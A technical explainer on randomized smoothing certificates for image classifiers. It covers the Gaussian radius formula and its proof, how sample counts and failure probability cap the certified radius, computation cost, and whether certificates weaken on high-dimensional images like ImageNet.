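# Randomized smoothing certificates on large images: how dimension limits the radius and the number of samples

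## What does a smoothing certificate promise, and how is it computed?

Randomized smoothing is a technique for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. A computer adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The share of copies in that class determines a distance, and no change to the input smaller than that distance can alter the result. The technique uses only the outputs of the underlying neural network, so researchers can apply it to large image classifiers that are too complicated for most other proof methods.

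A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The length of the list is the dimension, d. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. Images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528, which is 49 times as large. Only some parts of the theory of smoothing depend on d, and how well smoothing works on large images depends on which parts those are.

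### Perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier return the wrong class. An attacker with access to the network can find one using much the same gradient calculations used to train it. Current systems remain vulnerable. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) reports near-zero performance under attack for language models that accept images and have had no robust training. Many proposed defences stopped the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. A certificate also covers attacks not yet invented, because it guarantees that no perturbation up to a given size will change the predicted class.

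There are several ways to measure the size of a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the summed squares, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest absolute value of any entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A limit on the Euclidean norm lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted that a Euclidean norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8. A limit on the maximum norm applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can change all d entries by up to that limit at once.

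*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as a yes-or-no rule. The rule is sound, meaning that a "yes" for an image x at radius r implies that the classifier returns the same class for every image within distance r of x. It need not be complete, so a safe image may get a "no" because the proof is too weak. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the network and its weights but not the random noise, which the defender draws afresh for every query.

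A certificate guarantees that the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class, but the prediction itself may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. Every image receives a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong class.

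### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network f, the base classifier. Let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each of the d values of the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often on noisy copies:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

Call the probability of the winning class p. If p is greater than 1/2, then g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

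R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where distance means the Euclidean norm. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the bell curve: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, and the value grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Suppose a network returns "hummingbird" on 80% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. The radius is 0.5 × 0.84, or about 0.42. No perturbation with a Euclidean norm below 0.42 can change the smoothed classifier's answer, regardless of the network's architecture or weights.

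Cohen and colleagues stated the theorem in a slightly more general form that also includes the probability q of the runner-up class: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Since q is at most 1 − p, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), replacing q with 1 − p gives the shorter formula. This reduces the radius only slightly in practice, because most of the copies that miss the winning class usually land in a single other class.

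According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), guarantees before this result came first from differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about its input, and then from Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Both gave valid radii that were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues obtained the best possible radius by treating the problem as a statistical test between two bell curves.

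### Why the worst case is a half-space

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of the formula. The proof starts from the question of how low the probability of the winning class can fall at a point x′ at distance t from x, given that it equals p at x.

Gaussian noise with the same σ in every entry has the same distribution in every direction, so we can shift and rotate the coordinates to put x at the origin and x′ at distance t along the first axis. The noise in the other d − 1 coordinates has the same distribution around both points. Averaging over it leaves a function h(z), the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class when the first coordinate equals z. The problem now involves only two bell curves on a line, both with standard deviation σ, one centred at 0 and the other at t. The average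 of h under the curve at 0 is p. Among all functions h that satisfy this condition and take values between 0 and 1, the worst base classifier has the one with the smallest average under the curve at t.

At any position z, the height of the curve at t divided by the height of the curve at 0 is

exp(tz/σ² − t²/(2σ²)),

which rises steadily with z. A piece of probability under the curve at 0 therefore contributes least under the curve at t when it lies far to the left, on the side away from x′. If some h left room on the left and took positive values further right, then moving weight leftwards while keeping the average at p would lower the average at t. So the worst h equals 1 up to a cut-off and 0 beyond it, and the cut-off that makes the average equal p is z = σΦ⁻¹(p). (The printed proof has z/σ in place of tz/σ² in the exponent. The slip does no harm, since the argument needs only a ratio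 that rises with z.)

In the full space of images, the worst-case base classifier returns the winning class on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′ (a half-space), and another class on the other side. Its probability of returning the winning class under noise at x′ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), and any other base classifier with the same p has at least this probability. The probability stays above 1/2 exactly when t < σΦ⁻¹(p), which proves the formula. In the hummingbird example, the share of "hummingbird" answers could fall from 80% to 67% at a distance of 0.2, and to 50% at 0.42.

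The formula is also tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger radius from p alone. The base classifier could be the half-space with probability p at x, and the smoothed version of that classifier changes class just beyond R. A larger certified radius would therefore be wrong for that classifier.

For a particular network, however, the true distance may be much greater than R. Cohen and colleagues gave an extreme one-dimensional example. The base classifier returns class B inside an interval centred on x and class A everywhere else, and the interval holds slightly less than half of the noise around x. Moving away from x only reduces the share of noise that lands in the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and no perturbation can change its answer. The certified radius is still close to zero, because p is barely above 1/2. The wrong answers here lie on both sides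 of x, whereas in the half-space case they all lie on one side, but both arrangements can give the same p. Certificates that use more information than p are designed to recover some of the difference between R and the true distance.

### Where the dimension can enter

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) does not contain the dimension d. The proof reduces every problem to one coordinate, whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528, so two images with the same p and σ have the same Euclidean radius.

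Dimension can still matter in other ways. Converting a Euclidean radius into a guarantee in another norm, especially the maximum norm, can introduce a factor that depends on d. The amount of noise a network can tolerate before p falls sharply varies with the size and resolution of the images. A certificate that uses information beyond p, such as the gradient of p with respect to the image, requires estimating that information too, and the number of samples needed may grow with d. More samples, or a better way of drawing them, can reduce an estimation problem but cannot overcome a theoretical limit on the radius.

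### The certification procedure

For a neural network nobody can calculate p exactly, so a certificate in practice rests on a count. Cohen and colleagues proposed a procedure with two batches of noisy copies:

1. Classify a small pilot batch and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh and much larger batch of n copies, and count how many fall in the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound L on the probability of the candidate class. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which follows exactly from the binomial distribution and exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α.
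4. If L is greater than 1/2, report the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The bound needs a fresh batch because a class can win the pilot count partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would then make the bound too high. The guarantee holds even if the pilot batch picks the wrong candidate. A candidate that is not the true winner has probability at most 1/2, so L exceeds 1/2 with a chance of at most α, and the procedure usually abstains. For each image, the chance that the procedure reports an invalid class and radius is at most α.

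Cohen and colleagues used 100 pilot copies, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Standard practice has changed little since. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two stages, with 10,000 to 100,000 copies in the main batch. If 80,000 of 100,000 copies are classified as "hummingbird", L is about 0.796, and the radius at σ = 0.5 drops from 0.421 to about 0.414. The loss is small here but becomes severe when p is close to 1 or n is small.

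The count must include every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the network has low confidence and take the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a filter that discards nine copies in ten. If 90% of the remaining copies agree, only 9% of all the copies drawn both passed the filter and fell in that class, so using p = 0.9 in the formula is invalid. The proof applies to the probability of a fixed region under the bell curve. The share among the remaining copies is a ratio, and its denominator also changes as the image moves. In one of the paper's examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19 from the filtered vote, but the filtered classifier changes its answer at a distance of 0.10.

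The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier, but a deployed system must estimate that classifier's prediction from samples. An attacker can exploit this inside the certified radius with a perturbation that lowers the winning class's probability to just above 1/2. The exact classifier's prediction stays the same, but a limited number of samples cannot reliably distinguish the winning class from the runner-up, so a system that abstains on close votes will often abstain.

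### Certified accuracy

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network still recognises images under noise. Networks trained on clean images usually don't, and Lin and colleagues found that their certified accuracy is much lower than that of networks trained on noisy images. The standard remedy is to train on images with added noise of the same σ. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p, but it also lowers p by hiding more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

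Researchers summarise the result as certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. A wrong prediction counts as a failure however large its radius. The table compares the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues with those of Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025). *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, the 2025 paper, puts a large noise-removing network in front of a more modern classifier and trains that classifier to cope with the noise remover's errors.

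| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2019 figures come from 500 images with 100,000 noisy copies each, and the 2025 figures come from 100 images with 10,000 copies each. With 100 images, the standard error is four to five percentage points, well below the gains in the table. Both sets of results use the same formula for the radius, so the improvement comes from networks that keep p high under heavy noise.

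## How do the failure probability and the number of samples limit the radius?

The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, but a finite number of noisy copies can never show that p equals 1. Even if the base classifier gives the same answer on every copy, it might give a different answer on another one, so the procedure must allow for p being below 1. For a given σ, the sample count n and the failure probability α therefore limit the radius the procedure can report, however good the network is.

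### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose k of the n copies fall in the candidate class. The copies are independent, so k follows a binomial distribution with an unknown success probability p. For any hypothetical value u of that probability, the chance of seeing k or more successes is

T(u) = Σ C(n, j) uʲ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. T(u) rises steadily from 0 to 1 as u rises. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound L is the value of u at which T(u) = α. For any smaller value of u, a count as high as k would have a probability below α, and the method rules those values out.

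The guarantee holds because L exceeds the true p with probability at most α. T rises with u, so L can exceed p only if T(p) is below α. This happens only when the count falls in an upper tail that has total probability at most α under p.

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024), which covers certifying with fewer copies, notes that the bound has no closed form in general. It is one of several works that look for simpler substitutes.

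Software finds L numerically instead. Voráček (2024) states in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that no bound computed from the count alone, without extra randomness, is tighter than L.

The exact radius in the hummingbird example was 0.42. At α = 0.001, 80 votes out of 100 give L ≈ 0.65 and a radius of about 0.20, while 800 out of 1,000 give L ≈ 0.76 and a radius of 0.35. With 100,000 copies, the radius is within 0.01 of the exact value.

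### When every copy agrees

The bound does have a simple form in the most favourable case, k = n. The sum then contains only the term uⁿ, and solving uⁿ = α gives

L = α^(1/n).

No count can produce a higher bound, so no certificate can exceed

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

If all n = 100,000 answers match and α = 0.001, L is about 0.99993. A network that gave another class on one copy in 14,500 would still have a chance of about 0.001 of giving 100,000 matching answers, so such a result cannot rule out an error rate of that size.

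| Copies n | Bound L if all agree (α = 0.001) | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99999931 | 4.83σ | 2.41 |

This calculation does not involve the dimension d, because the data are only n yes-or-no answers. The error in estimating a gradient, however, grows with d.

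The network also limits the radius, separately from the sampling ceiling. If the true p is 0.99, the label-probability certificate cannot exceed 2.33σ even with unlimited sampling. The sampling ceiling matters for images where the network gives almost every noisy copy the same label.

### The price of a larger radius and of a smaller α

To find the number of copies needed for a ceiling of kσ (k now being a multiple of σ, not a count), set α^(1/n) equal to Φ(k) and solve for n:

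n = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(k)) ≈ ln(1/α) / (1 − Φ(k)).

The approximation holds when Φ(k) is close to 1. The numerator contains the failure probability, and the denominator contains the radius.

For large k, the tail 1 − Φ(k) is close to exp(−k²/2)/(k√(2π)), so the number of copies n needed for a ceiling of kσ grows roughly as k exp(k²/2). At α = 0.001, a ceiling of 2σ takes about 300 copies, 3σ about 5,100, 4σ about 218,000, 5σ about 24 million, and 6σ about 7 billion. These are minimums, since they assume that no copy disagrees. Cohen and colleagues gave a rough figure of 100,000 for 4σ, but 100,000 copies reach only 3.81σ.

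For a given maximum certifiable radius, the number of samples needed is proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the failure probability. Cutting α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ therefore doubles the number of samples, and cutting it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ triples it.

Most images fall below the maximum radius that α and n allow, but lowering α for them requires a similar increase in the number of copies. Voráček gives the width of the confidence interval as roughly √(p(1 − p) ln(1/α)/n) when many copies disagree, and ln(1/α)/n when only a few do. In both cases, keeping the width fixed requires n to grow in proportion to ln(1/α). A more exact calculation with the normal distribution shows that lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes about 2.4 times as many copies for intermediate values of p.

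In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) propose a network whose certificates need no sampling. They argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would require significantly more noisy images. The formula does not support the second claim for any ordinary reduction, since a rate a thousand times lower requires only 2 to 2.4 times as many images. If n stays at 100,000 and α is set to 10⁻⁶, the ceiling falls only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and the hummingbird radius from 0.414 to 0.410. Cohen and colleagues likewise found in their ImageNet experiments that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

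The first part of the objection is correct if the application requires certainty. At α = 0 the bound α^(1/n) is zero for every n, so sampling can never give an absolute guarantee. Hu and colleagues are also right that the procedure takes a lot of computation, but this is mostly because of the radius, not the failure probability. Doubling n from 100,000 to 200,000 can make the failure probability a thousand times smaller with the ceiling still at 3.81σ, or raise the ceiling to 3.98σ with the same failure probability.

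### One image or a whole test set

The failure probability α applies to each image separately. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so with α = 0.001 the expected number of false certificates is at most 50.

The actual number of false certificates is probably much lower. A certificate can still be correct when its bound L is above the true p, because the distance to a change of class is often greater than σΦ⁻¹(p). For images with p above α^(1/n), L cannot exceed p. But 50 is the limit that the guarantee supports, and there is no way to tell from it which images are affected.

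A stronger guarantee would cover all m certificates at once. The standard method is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each test at α/m. The probability that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so it stays at or below α. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the correction remains valid when the tests depend on one another.

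For 50,000 images and a joint failure probability of 0.001, each image gets α = 2 × 10⁻⁸. With n fixed at 100,000, the ceiling falls to 3.57σ. Keeping the same ceiling as at α = 0.001 takes ln(5 × 10⁷)/ln(1,000) ≈ 2.6 times as many copies per image, and keeping the same precision for intermediate values of p takes about 3.2 times as many. A billion certificates with the same joint failure probability would need only about four times as many copies per image as at α = 0.001 to keep the same ceiling.

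Reporting certified accuracy does not require every certificate to be valid, because a few false ones barely change the percentage. Cohen and colleagues proved a correction for this purpose. Suppose that Y of m test images receive the correct class and a radius of at least r. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy at r is no lower than

(1/(1 − α)) × [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)].

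The terms subtracted from Y/m allow for the expected share of false certificates and for chance variation in a finite test set. With α = ρ = 0.001, a measured accuracy of 49% becomes a guaranteed 48% on 500 images and 48.9% on 50,000. The correction applies only to these test images and does not cover the error in using them to represent a larger population.

The failure probability α must also cover repeated tests of one image. If 100,000 noisy copies give too small a radius, an analyst cannot draw more and compute a new bound at the same α, because the first attempt has already used all of the permitted failure probability. The analyst must divide α among the attempts in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

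### Sudden drops and lost radius

Plots of certified accuracy against radius usually decline gradually and then drop straight to zero. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls" in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*. They occur at the ceiling, the largest radius that can be certified for a given noise level σ, number of samples and failure probability. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.50, certified accuracy is 37% at radius 1.0, 29% at 1.5 and zero at 2.0, and the ceiling for their 100,000 samples is 1.91. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 25% at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0, and the ceiling is 0.95.

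(One summary table in the paper gives σ = 0.50 as the noise level behind the 19% accuracy at radius 2.0. This must be a misprint, since the ceiling rules it out, and the detailed results give σ = 1.00.)

The smoothed classifier may still be robust at the distance where a drop of this kind occurs. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier with a flat boundary, for which the exact formula gives the true distance. They move a point away from the boundary, with σ = 1, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The certified radius follows the distance at first, then stays just below 4 however far the point moves.

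Raising σ increases the maximum certifiable radius in proportion, without any extra copies. A radius of 2.0 is 4σ at σ = 0.50 but only 2σ at σ = 1.00, so the minimum number of copies falls from 218,000 to about 300. However, heavier noise lowers accuracy, and more sampling cannot recover that loss. Voráček reduces the drop caused by finite sampling in another way, adding a random number to the calculation of the bound so that its failure probability is exactly α.

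Súkeník and colleagues also found that sampling removes the largest share of the radius when p is close to 1/2 or 1. The table shows this effect for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, assuming the count equals its expected value.

| True p | Exact radius | Certified radius | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.025σ | 0.013σ | 49% |
| 0.60 | 0.253σ | 0.241σ | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.842σ | 0.828σ | 2% |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.29σ | 2% |
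| 0.9999 | 3.72σ | 3.49σ | 6% |
| 0.999999 | 4.75σ | 3.81σ | 20% |

When p is near 1/2, the exact radius is close to zero, so a small error in p removes much of it. The absolute loss is tiny, but it can determine whether an image gets a certificate. At α = 0.001, a class needs at least 66 of 100 votes to avoid an abstention, about 55% of 1,000 votes, or 50.5% of 100,000.

Heavy noise creates a related problem by spreading the votes over many classes. If the winner has 45% and the runner-up 20%, the short formula gives no certificate because p is below 1/2. The longer formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), gives 0.36σ, but it requires an upper bound on q as well as a lower bound on p. Delattre and colleagues describe a procedure that divides α among all the classes, which on ImageNet means 1,000 bounds at 10⁻⁶ each. This lowers the maximum radius with 100,000 copies to 3.64σ, so the longer formula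 gives a larger radius when the votes are divided but a slightly smaller one when they are nearly unanimous. To reduce this loss, they use a pilot batch to merge unlikely classes into a few groups and divide α among the groups.

### The cost of the standard procedure

Every copy requires a full pass through the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. A joint guarantee over the whole set, with the same ceiling, would raise this to about 3,900 hours. Hu and colleagues report that the computing time has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 images.

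Raising the ceiling to larger multiples of σ soon becomes impractical. At the 2019 speed, the 24 million copies needed for a 5σ ceiling would take more than seven hours per image, and the 7 billion for 6σ would take about three months. With a processor ten times as fast, increasing the sample from 100,000 copies per image to 1 million would take no extra time, but it would raise the ceiling by only about half a σ.

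On CIFAR-10, certification took 15 seconds per image with the same number of copies. The two experiments used different networks, and ImageNet took longer because each copy took more work to classify. Larger images can make each copy slower to classify, but they do not change the number of copies that the bound requires.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the two leading classes, and the smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies per ImageNet image at σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier labelled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 1,000 copies, it abstained on 4%.

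Checking whether an image is safe at one chosen radius also often takes far fewer than 100,000 copies. Voráček describes a trade-off between n, α and the probability of missing a valid certificate. Standard practice fixes n and α and accepts whatever probability of a miss results. To certify a radius of 0.5σ, for example, p must exceed 0.691. If the true p is 0.80, about 600 copies are enough to keep both α and the probability of a miss near 0.001. If it is 0.70, the same reliability takes about 110,000 copies, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between p and 0.691. Methods that adapt n to each image use fewer copies when this gap is large.

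## Does the Euclidean certificate weaken as images grow?

The number of noisy copies needed to estimate p does not depend on image size, but researchers disagree about whether the radius does. Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise and can therefore have larger radii. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit on the radius of order 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q), where d is the input dimension and q is the exponent of the norm. For the Euclidean norm, q is 2, so the power of d is zero and the limit does not shrink with dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states that the upper bound on the Euclidean radius falls as 1/√d. At that rate, ImageNet radii would be a seventh of CIFAR-10 radii.

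The mathematics behind each claim is sound. The conclusions differ because each one holds something different fixed as d grows.

### Where the factor 1/√d comes from

Xia and colleagues took the factor from Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, who studied all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin. Let Ψ(ρ) be the probability that the noise has a Euclidean norm below ρ, so that Ψ⁻¹(u) is the radius of a ball containing a share u of the noise. Their bound on the certified radius r is

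r < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(p/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷)).

The bound follows from a short argument when the noise has the same distribution in every direction. Among noise vectors inside a ball of radius ρ around x, the standard deviation along any axis through x is at most about ρ/√d. A flat cut perpendicular to the axis at distance 5ρ/√d from x therefore removes less than 5 parts in 10 million of the noise in the ball. Suppose the base classifier returns the winning class in the rest of the ball and another class everywhere else. If x moves along the axis to the cut, half of its noise lands beyond the cut and the winning class receives less than half of the votes, so no valid certificate can extend that far. Choosing ρ so that the winning class has probability p at the original x gives the formula.

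The bound contains 1/√d, but Ψ⁻¹ also depends on d. The squared norm of Gaussian noise is a sum of d terms that each average σ², so the norm is close to σ√d. At σ = 0.25 this is about 14 on CIFAR-10 and 97 on ImageNet. The √d and 1/√d cancel, leaving a bound of about 5σ at any image size. For p = 0.999 the bound is 5.20σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.03σ on ImageNet, while the exact formula gives 3.09σ on both.

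For Gaussian noise on images of these sizes, the bound never improves on the exact formula. It applies only when p is below 1 − 5×10⁻⁷, where the exact radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is still below 4.9σ. The bound is useful because it also covers other noise distributions. If the norm of the noise varies little, no distribution in this family can certify a radius much larger than five times the standard deviation of the noise in each value.

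The curve falls in both papers because of the choice of σ. Wu and colleagues plotted their bound with σ = 1/√d and p = 0.999, and Xia and colleagues used the same settings. As the image grows, this σ keeps the total noise energy, σ²d, equal to 1, so each value receives less noise. On ImageNet, σ is 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 brightness levels and about a hundredth of the smallest σ that Cohen and colleagues used on that dataset. The exact radius at this σ would be 0.008.

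If the total noise energy is fixed, the radius falls as 1/√d, but a larger image doesn't require that energy to stay fixed. Suppose we add a black border to a CIFAR-10 image until it measures 224 by 224 pixels, and the base classifier ignores the border. The dimension is 49 times as large, but the extra noise energy is all in the border, so p at a given σ stays the same, and so does the radius.

| Held fixed as d grows | Noise level σ | Radius at the same p |
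|---|---|---|
| Noise in each value | constant | constant |
| Total noise energy σ²d | falls as 1/√d | falls as 1/√d |
| Noise left after averaging an enlarged image back to its old size | grows as √d | grows as √d |

All three rows follow from R = σΦ⁻¹(p), so they are compatible. For Gaussian noise with fixed σ and p, the radius cannot shrink as 1/√d, because the formula does not depend on d.

Other noise distributions can lose radius at this rate even at a fixed σ. Kumar and colleagues showed this for uniform noise. If the noise added to each value is uniform between −λ and λ, the noisy copies fill a cube around x. Shifting the image by t/√d in every coordinate moves it a Euclidean distance t, and the old and new cubes overlap in a share (1 − t/(2λ√d))^d of their volume, or about exp(−t√d/(2λ)). Suppose the base classifier returns the winning class inside the old cube and one other class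 everywhere else. Then p = 1 at x, but the smoothed answer changes once the overlap falls below one half, at t ≈ 1.39λ/√d. The standard deviation of this noise is λ/√3, so the radius is at most about 0.043σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.006σ on ImageNet. Gaussian noise has no sharp edge, so the same shift changes its distribution much less.

### The resolution argument

Cohen and colleagues recognised that a radius formula without d might seem to favour small images, since a fixed radius is less impressive on a larger one. They answered that σ can grow with resolution, and illustrated this with a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and 224 by 224 pixels. With noise at σ = 0.5, the bird is easy to recognise in the large version but not in the small one.

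The argument can be made exact. Suppose an image has k times as many pixels along each side as a smaller version, and averaging each k-by-k block of the large image gives the small one. Start with a smoothed classifier for small images that has noise level σ and radius R, and build one for large images:

1. Add noise with standard deviation kσ to every value of the large image.
2. Average each block of k² pixels, separately in each colour. The mean of k² independent noise values has standard deviation kσ/√(k²) = σ.
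3. Give the result to the base classifier for small images.

The base classifier receives the same distribution of noisy images as before, so p is unchanged. The noise level in the radius formula is now kσ, so the certified radius is kR. Cohen and colleagues proved the case k = 2, and the same steps work for any whole number k. In their hummingbird picture k is 4, so averaging the large noisy image down to 56 by 56 pixels would leave noise of only 0.125, a quarter of the noise in the small image.

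Enlarging an image by repeating every pixel k² times multiplies all Euclidean distances by k, because every squared difference now appears k² times. A radius of kR on the large image therefore gives the same protection as R on the small one against changes that look the same at both sizes.

Any robust classifier can get this gain, with or without smoothing. Averaging blocks reduces the Euclidean norm of any perturbation by a factor of at least k, so averaging the image first multiplies the classifier's radius by k. Fine patterns that average to zero within each block have no effect. A network that uses the full resolution could do better than this construction, but it could also become sensitive to fine patterns that averaging removes.

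In principle, then, a network for 224-pixel images can tolerate seven times as much noise as a network for 32-pixel versions of the same images, with the same accuracy. This comparison does not apply to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contain different photographs and classes.

### Why equal radii give unequal protection

If an attacker spreads a perturbation of norm r evenly over an image with d values, each value changes by r/√d. At a radius of 0.5, this is 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33 on ImageNet. Because ordinary image files store whole levels, an attacker within this radius could change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by two levels, but only about 16,000 of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by one level.

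ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the radius must be √49 = 7 times as large to allow the same average squared change per value.

| Radius on CIFAR-10 | Matching radius on ImageNet | Even change per value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

The factor of seven also applies to a sticker that covers a fixed share of the picture, but not to an attack on a fixed number of pixels. A change in one value from black to full brightness has a norm of 1.0 on an image of any size, although one pixel covers a much smaller share of a large picture.

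By this measure, protection on ImageNet is much weaker. In the 2019 experiments, 43% of CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The matching radius for ImageNet is 3.5, where the figure can be at most 12%, the share certified at 3.0. In the 2025 results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at 3.0 is 29%, while CIFAR-10 networks with a comparable design reach 57% at 0.5.

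### How much noise networks tolerate at each image size

A certificate at a given multiple of σ requires the same p on both datasets. For example, a radius of 2σ requires p of at least 0.977. Comparing the datasets at the same σ and radius therefore directly tests noise tolerance. The table compares the results of Cohen and colleagues with those in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which tests networks that remove the noise before classifying.

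| Base classifiers | σ | Radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images, 2019 | 0.25 | 0 | 77% | 67% |
| | 0.25 | 0.5 | 42% | 49% |
| | 0.50 | 0 | 66% | 57% |
| | 0.50 | 1.0 | 22% | 37% |
| | 1.00 | 0 | 47% | 44% |
| | 1.00 | 1.5 | 14% | 26% |
| With noise removal, 2025 | 0.50 | 0 | 73% | 74% |
| | 0.50 | 1.0 | 29% | 52% |
| | 1.00 | 0 | 48% | 56% |
| | 1.00 | 2.0 | 5% | 24% |

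The 2019 ImageNet networks label fewer images correctly, as expected with 1,000 classes instead of ten, but their certified accuracy is higher in every comparison at a positive radius. When an ImageNet network recognises an image under noise, it is more likely to recognise nearly every noisy copy.

Xia and colleagues' own experiments show the same pattern. With ordinary smoothing and training on noisy images, they measured an average radius among correctly classified images of 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on ImageNet at σ = 0.50, and 0.43 and 0.48 at σ = 0.25. If the radius had fallen as 1/√d from the CIFAR-10 values, the ImageNet averages would have been below 0.08.

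Wu and colleagues reported that the gap between their bounds and the certified radius is small on real data. However, their CIFAR-10 experiment used images of only one size, so it cannot show how the radius changes with dimension.

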